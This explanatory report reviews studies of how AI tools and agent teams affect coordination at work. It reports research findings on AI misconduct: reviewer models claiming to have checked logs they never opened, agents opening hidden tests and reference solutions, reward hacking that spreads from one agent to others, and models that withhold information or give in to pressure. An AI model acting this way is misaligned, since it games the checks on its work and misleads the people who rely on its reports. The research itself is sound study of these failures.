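The interviews are not enough to add up these costs and savings. The researchers recruited both enthusiasts and critics and asked for one example of the agent helping and one of it doing harm, so the mix of good and bad stories partly reflects their questions. Four of the 17 interviewees had used the agent for only a week, which may be too short to judge its effect on teamwork, since the randomised student teams' ratings of their teamwork changed over several weeks. The chat logs, which contain more than 41,000 messages from people and the agent, could show how often people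 ignored or corrected it, but Qadri and colleagues leave that analysis to future studies.

### AI built for one user at a time

One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who also worked on the consulting and Procter & Gamble experiments, argues that this confusion comes from how companies have designed AI. He calls AI a "single-player technology" because it is built for one person who works with one AI or directs many agents. If a company gives a powerful AI to each of its 10,000 employees, he writes, it simply has 10,000 private accounts.

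Mollick bases this partly on conversations with executives at companies that adopted AI aggressively. They tell him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, and that the rest of the company is struggling to coordinate with them. Nobody timed these teams, and the executives may remember the most spectacular cases. Still, the pattern fits the earlier models, in which people who produce more also leave others with more work to combine.

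His own team uses Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that adds the company's AI, Claude, to a group's Slack channels. He reports that it takes orders from everyone and generates a lot of material. When it needs information, it asks whoever started the task, which adds a handoff because that person then has to pass the question on to the colleague who would know.

Mollick also worries that an AI on a team may serve whoever works hardest to convince it. He cites a benchmark, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on 240 tasks. The benchmark scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so a failure in the team version was more likely to reflect poor teamwork than a lack of ability.

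In some of these tasks, the model and a teammate divide up resources, such as food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The model is instructed to find the split with the highest combined value for both sides. Five leading models found it every time when they worked alone, and 84% of the time with an ordinary teammate. When the teammate pressed for a worse split, appealed to guilt and threatened to walk away, the models fully succeeded in 14% of runs and accepted the worse split in 81%.

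The two sides together lost little value. The deals that the leading models made under pressure were worth 95% of the best possible total on average. In the camping example, Claude Opus 5.5 settled for 37 points instead of 39. Across most of the models, those that gave in kept 93% of the possible value, while those that held firm but missed the best deal kept 92%. The pushy teammate was a script with fixed lines, and the model was one of the two parties to the deal. An office assistant shared by several people would instead have to choose between their requests, so the benchmark supports Mollick's worry only indirectly.

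Some other tasks are closer to everyday coordination. In one, the model works as a buyer for a university and learns that a supplier will raise its prices by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677, while Claude Opus 5.5 protected only its own orders from the increase.

The leading models also did worse when they took over from a weaker model that had cheated or written a false record. They passed 81% of the tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In many of the failures on coding tasks, the model taking over pointed out the cheat but left it in the code.

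Two Claude models became less reliable reviewers as their teams grew. In one task, a model had to check its teammates' test logs, with a forbidden change hidden in one of them. With 16 teammates, the Claude models opened only some of the logs, missed the problem and still made claims about all of them in 74% of runs. This never happened with one or four teammates. The two OpenAI models tested checked all 16 logs every time. A manager who received the Claude models' report would think the review was finished, and later repairs could use up the time apparently saved.

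Models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points in their overall teamwork scores on the benchmark. Imas and colleagues similarly distinguished competence from coordination in their model of the firm, and the benchmark results give some evidence that the two can differ in practice.

### Twelve researchers and 100 minutes

Teams of people can also have trouble when each member uses a private AI. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave twelve AI researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. They worked in three teams of four, with a strict deadline for each stage, and could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT or Copilot. A silent observer sat with each team and recorded when people used AI and what they did with the results.

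Participants found AI useful for their own work, such as reviewing literature, refining ideas and carrying out plans they had already specified. They ran into difficulties when they had to combine the results. On one team, Claude drafted a summary of the hypothesis with so many unexplained acronyms that other members struggled to understand it. On another, one person decided alone how to merge everyone's material. The third team logged idle time while waiting for a dataset to be chosen.

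The teams had trouble judging together whether the AI's output was right, for two reasons. The tools produced text faster than four people could read it closely enough to catch a serious mistake. Each person had also worked with the AI in a private session, so teammates could see the answer but not the question, the assumptions or the options that the person had already rejected. More time would have helped them read the output, but they would still have needed to explain their sessions to one another.

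Two teams admitted that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team decided not to use AI to design its experiment, a stage where mistakes would have been especially hard to undo. When the researchers asked the teams what they would change, all three wanted to do the stages together, one after another, instead of working in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one result as it was and modified five, and the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may still have checked some or all of these results, because the observers could record only decisions that people made openly and may have been too busy to write everything down.

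The evidence is too weak to support the claim in the paper's full title that the research "didn't" work. Nobody scored the quality of the papers, and no team worked without AI. Twelve people with 100 minutes to write a paper would probably have skipped some checks even without AI. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge these limits and present their explanations as hypotheses for larger studies.

They suggest that AI tools should connect colleagues' work and prompt them to review important results together. But they also describe an experiment suggesting that bringing AI into a conversation doesn't always help. Farach and colleagues studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, and had some pairs talk through their work and then use Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. These pairs were much less likely to produce a document at all, and the documents they did produce scored about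 five points lower on a 22-point scale. Some people dropped out, and the grading was sensitive to document length, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the method.

### Companies that reorganised roles

Firms can also change people's jobs to suit the tools. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, ranging from law firms to trucking companies. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the companies were all US customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the whole economy.

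The interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI. *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech summary by AI Founders, reports that tools that fitted into existing routines mostly brought very little benefit, and that the people checking the output were the bottleneck. The second finding is consistent with the longer review times that Chen and Stratton measured at software firms.

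AI now drafts some legal documents that junior lawyers used to write. Some law firms have junior and senior lawyers review these drafts together so that the juniors still learn to exercise judgement. This joint review replaces a handoff between them. The firm saves the junior's writing time, but a study that timed only the drafting would miss the time both lawyers now spend on the review.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because a company that reorganises around Claude will probably buy more of it and find it harder to leave. The sample also contains only current customers, so it omits any firm that reorganised, was disappointed and cancelled its subscription. Even an independent researcher would have trouble establishing cause from these interviews, because managers are more likely to change people's jobs where they already expect a large gain. The most valuable uses might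 therefore have been valuable without the change.

The less flattering findings are more convincing because Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate them. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, describes what workers called "Claude grenades". Heavy users of AI sent the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions, or used Claude to email the whole company, and left their colleagues to work out what the messages meant. One colleague replied that he would not read AI emails. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions.

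The interviews also give a reason to doubt surveys of time saved. One executive found that employees didn't want to admit how much time AI saved them, because they hoped to spend the extra ten hours a week walking their dogs. Workers who hide their gains from an employer may also hide them in the employer's surveys.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), also a company's study of its own staff, reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Instead, many built tools to monitor the agents. Code per employee and sales per salesperson both rose.

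Coordination probably rose too. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The median Anthropic employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, whereas the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial found no clear change in meeting time. But Anthropic's figure is a comparison only with the company's own past, and a growing company might have held more meetings even without agents.

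### Time saved and time passed on

Surveys can reach many more people than interviews, but they usually rely on respondents' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. The developers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, by Niederhoffer and colleagues, reports a 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to move a task forward. BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Forty percent of the employees said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took them an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with.

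Niederhoffer and colleagues used the respondents' salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month for each affected worker, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. This is one of the few estimates of what AI costs the recipient. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT saved the writer 11 minutes per document. If a colleague really needed 116 minutes to deal with one bad document, that would cancel the time saved on about ten other documents.

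That comparison probably makes AI look worse than it is, because a short press release would rarely take a colleague two hours to sort out. People also remember irritating cases better than ordinary ones, and recipients often have to guess whether AI wrote something. The $9 million figure leaves out the time senders saved and the cost of the bad work people sent each other before AI. BetterUp also benefits if companies think they need help with how their staff use AI. The survey is good evidence that many workers believe they are cleaning up after AI, but it doesn't reliably measure how many hours they lose.

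### Knowing whom to ask

Some coordination costs may take much longer to appear. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for a group's shared system of knowing who knows what. Someone working on the bus report doesn't have to understand every fare rule if she knows which colleague does.

Figge, Anderson and Lewis argued in 2026 that AI can make individuals more capable while weakening their shared knowledge. Anderson's *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse* describes two ways this could happen. AI may let people specialise so quickly that they no longer understand one another's work, or it may take over tasks that used to build shared knowledge.

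Suppose an engineer asks a colleague how the billing system works. She gets an answer and learns that he understands billing, while he learns what she is working on and may warn her about a related problem. If she asks an AI tool instead, she may get the same answer sooner without interrupting him, but neither learns anything about the other. When the billing system fails months later in a way the AI can't explain, she may not know whom to call.

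There is some evidence for the first step, in which people ask AI for help instead of their co-workers. Engineers interviewed by Ulfsnes and colleagues were doing this. In Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, employees say they now go to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and some report fewer opportunities for mentoring and collaboration. The later steps, in which the team loses track of who knows what and then works less well together, come from modelling. To test them, researchers could give AI to some teams at random and ask every member, beforehand and a year later, which colleague they would go to with particular problems.

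In separate research, Anderson and other colleagues combined interviews with simulations of software projects. The simulated projects built up "technical debt", shortcuts that make today's work easier but later work harder. On long projects, this debt cancelled much of the initial gain from AI. Anderson concludes that organisations with less experienced workers should rely on AI less, because those workers are less able to spot such problems. In the customer support study, novices gained the most from AI, but each of their chats ended within the hour and left little for anyone else to maintain.

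AI could also strengthen a team's knowledge of who knows what. When Team Agent found the lost design document, the technical lead presumably also learned which colleague had written it.

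## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Nobody records how long colleagues spend talking in a corridor, but AI agents communicate through software, so researchers can log every message and nearly every file that one agent writes and another reads. Researchers can also repeat an experiment with agents many times. Comparing whole teams of people can take hundreds of teams, more than most firms could supply, but a university research group can run that many teams of agents.

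### Counting messages and files

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged 1,902 runs in which teams of up to sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on small programming jobs. Each agent had its own instructions and could message another agent or the whole team. The researchers turned each run's log into a network in which a message linked two agents, and reading or writing a file linked an agent to that file. They recorded the time and size of every link. Automatic tests checked whether the finished program worked.

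In one job, the researchers split the specification for an order-processing program into four parts, such as the rules for valid orders and the calculation of discounts. They distributed the parts among the agents without telling them who held which, so the agents had to ask one another for the information they lacked. In the other job, each agent was responsible for one or more consecutive steps in a chain and had to agree with its neighbours on how data would pass between them. In Thompson's terms, the chain is sequential work, while the shared specification is closer to reciprocal work.

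On the shared specification, messages per run rose from 6 with two agents to 29 with four and 71 with eight. This was slower than the growth in Brooks's count of pairs, which rises from 1 to 28. Each pair exchanged about six messages in the smallest team and two or three in the largest. Much of the growth in messages came from each pair's first contact, which mostly happened early in the run.

In the eight-agent teams, four agents held no part of the specification and sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the growth came from team size rather than overstaffing. A longer chain of sixteen steps avoided this problem by giving every agent work. Messages per run rose from 21 with four agents to 47 with eight, then stayed at 47 with sixteen.

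The largest teams kept the number of messages down by switching from individual messages to broadcasts. Destefanis and Aste conclude that the extra messaging needed as a team grows falls to zero, but this is true only of sending. A run with eight agents had about 35 individual messages and 12 broadcasts, which makes about 120 readings if every agent read every broadcast. A run with sixteen agents had 12 individual messages and 34 broadcasts, or more than 500 readings. An agent can read a short message quickly, but a person copied in on all 34 broadcasts might not be able to read them as fast.

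The kind of work also affected how many teammates each agent communicated with, in line with Thompson's ordering. In teams of eight, agents working on the shared specification communicated repeatedly with an average of 5.5 of their seven teammates, compared with only three for agents working on the chain.

Destefanis and Aste also tested whether agents generate less text when they coordinate through shared files, which an agent writes once and everyone can read. They compared teams that had to pass all information through files with teams that could choose whether to use them. The table shows the change in output tokens, the units of text that a model writes.

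| Job | Four agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared specification | 25% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Chain | 17% more | 10% more |

On the shared specification, files replaced many repeated messages. On the chain, agents already passed most of their work through files, so the rule only made them write more. With sixteen agents on the long chain, it raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and every run succeeded with or without the rule.

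The same team could behave very differently from one round of runs to the next. In one extreme case, an identical set-up averaged 31 messages per run in one round and two in another. A single run of an agent team is therefore weak evidence of how much effort coordination takes.

Some agents had also opened the hidden tests, in 234 runs, and read the reference solution in 77. Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important comparisons in 244 further runs, with decoys in place of the hidden files. Agents opened the decoy test file in 80% of these runs, but requiring files still replaced most of the messages, as it had before.

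### A rounding rule that nobody owned

One of the chains had eight steps and produced invoices. Teams of two or four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight failed in all ten, each time because of rounding.

Step seven's instructions were to pass on the tax unrounded, and step eight's were to round every figure once, at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and could reconcile the two instructions. In the teams of eight, a different agent handled each step, and neither was responsible for the rounding rule as a whole. The teams of eight discussed rounding in all ten runs and exchanged more messages than the teams of four, but never settled how to do it.

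Each agent had done its step correctly, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the error. The finished program also ran, but its answers were wrong. The error resembles the one with the return tickets in the bus report.

Destefanis and Aste tested an obvious remedy, naming a coordinator. In some runs on the shared specification, they gave two agents contradictory rules and told one agent in its instructions that it was the coordinator. In the runs with decoys, teams with a coordinator succeeded 74% of the time and teams without one 76%. But the coordinator had only the title, with no extra information and no control over who spoke to whom. The result is therefore weak evidence about a coordinator with real authority, or about one who is unusually good at the job, like the one in Imas and colleagues' model.

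### When a team beats one agent

Managers also need to know whether to use a team at all. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a lead agent, debated as equals, or did both. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, and kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the most capable were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

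| Kind of task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, from the worst kind to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and a lead agent combines the results. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent can make a wall in three quick steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team might assign one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, which every agent can already see. The messages between them then use up computing that the team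 needs for planning.

Teams of agents working under a lead agent had an average success rate of 46%, compared with 47% for a single agent, but took 28 turns per task instead of seven. Teams whose agents also talked among themselves took 44 turns and did slightly worse. An experiment that recorded only success would have missed most of the burden of coordination.

Imas and colleagues cite the study's figure that agents working without coordination amplify errors up to 17.2 times. This is an estimate, based on logs, of the extra computing work that errors cause. The share of failed tasks rose much less, from 53% with one agent to 63% with uncoordinated agents.

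Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule correctly predicted the effect of teams in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, its statistical support is weak once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks, which is six. In the office tasks, one kind of team also improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

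If the rule still holds, better models will make teams less useful on any given task, because one agent will more often be good enough. But people may give better models harder tasks, where a team could help again.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 logs from seven popular systems for building agent teams and sorted the failures into 14 types. The systems, which used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, failed on 41% to 87% of tasks.

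Those failure rates don't measure coordination cost, because a single agent would also have failed some of the tasks. Using the same categories, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes about 32% of failures to misalignment between agents, such as one agent not asking about an unclear instruction. Other failures, such as repeating a finished step or stopping too early, can happen to an agent working alone. Cemri and colleagues also found that changing one system's workflow while keeping the same model improved its results by 9.4%, so at least some failures came from how people had organised the team.

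### More agents or longer reasoning

Adding agents uses computing power that one agent could instead use to think longer. *PACE* (2026) compares Kim and colleagues' results with those of Tran and Kiela, who tested questions that require combining several facts. With 100 tokens for thinking, agents that debated scored about eight percentage points higher than one agent, but neither setup had enough tokens to finish its reasoning. With 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, one agent scored two to four points higher.

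Imas and colleagues cite Toby Ord's essay *Swarm scaling* (September 2026) and a paper by Bertalanič and Fortuna for the finding that adding agents yields roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. A team may still be worth using when time is short, because agents can work in parallel, whereas a long chain of reasoning has to run in sequence.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total number of tokens, which is what a firm pays for, kept rising as the team grew.

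According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems found it hard to get the agents to coordinate productively. In training, the agents easily fell into working independently instead of dividing the work.

### How one agent's cheating spreads

Testing agents one at a time can also badly mislead researchers about how honestly they will work in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the test and to report a task that they couldn't complete as specified. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

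When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether the tests had accepted it. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This is a clear case of interference, since one agent's behaviour changed another's results. Someone who used the solo test to plan repairs would expect to redo 7% of the programs, but might have to redo nearly all of them.

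Part of the gap between 7% and 94% came from the instructions, which told teams that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment kept the instructions the same and varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, much as a randomised saturation design varies the share of people given the tool.

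| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat caused most of the harm. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

Reviewing the work helped less than one might expect, because bad work influenced other agents even after the reviewer had caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record still cheated. A warning in the team chat worked better, cutting the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84 when the record had no labels. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

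Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so 94% isn't a forecast for ordinary projects. The comparison between agents that differed only in what they had seen is much stronger evidence, and most studies of people using AI tools have no similar comparison.

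### How far this applies to teams that include people

The agents in the invoice chain failed even though they were copies of one model, because each had different instructions. Some economists expect agents to eventually coordinate better than people, because agents have no careers, don't get tired, and can copy context to one another.

Destefanis and Aste withheld information to make the agents coordinate. Giving all eight agents the full specification, as a firm could, might have prevented the rounding error and many of the messages. Human specialists usually can't avoid starting with different knowledge, so in this respect the experiment may describe teams of people better than it describes well-designed teams of agents.

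AI agents don't always help one another, even though they have no careers to protect. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 conference paper, tested eight models that were instructed to maximise the group's revenue and could help one another without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the results of models that lacked skill.

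In Destefanis and Aste's teams of eight agents, each agent sent repeated messages to between two and five colleagues. Older management research put the number of people one manager can supervise at about five. Destefanis and Aste do not claim that the two figures have a common cause, because the number of contacts varied so much with the task.

The larger difference from office work is that these agent teams included no people. Researchers set the goals in advance, and automatic tests did nearly all the checking. In a firm, people usually do at least some of both, and their time costs far more than the agents' messages. Destefanis and Aste put the cost of output tokens for a run with eight agents at about $4.30, or $2.50 when the agents had to use files. The $1.80 saved would pay for about two minutes of work at $50 an hour. A team of agents that wrote twice as many messages but saved its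 user five minutes of checking would probably be the better choice.

Waiting time may change even more. An agent can answer another within seconds, but most delays in Anthropic employees' Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. The tests of agent teams could not have found these delays, even with careful message logs.

A person could also have prevented the rounding error with one sentence telling both agents where to round, but she would have had to know that the two instructions had gone to different agents. A chain of eight agents has seven boundaries between agents, and a chain of sixteen has fifteen. She can't see these boundaries if she reads only the finished program.
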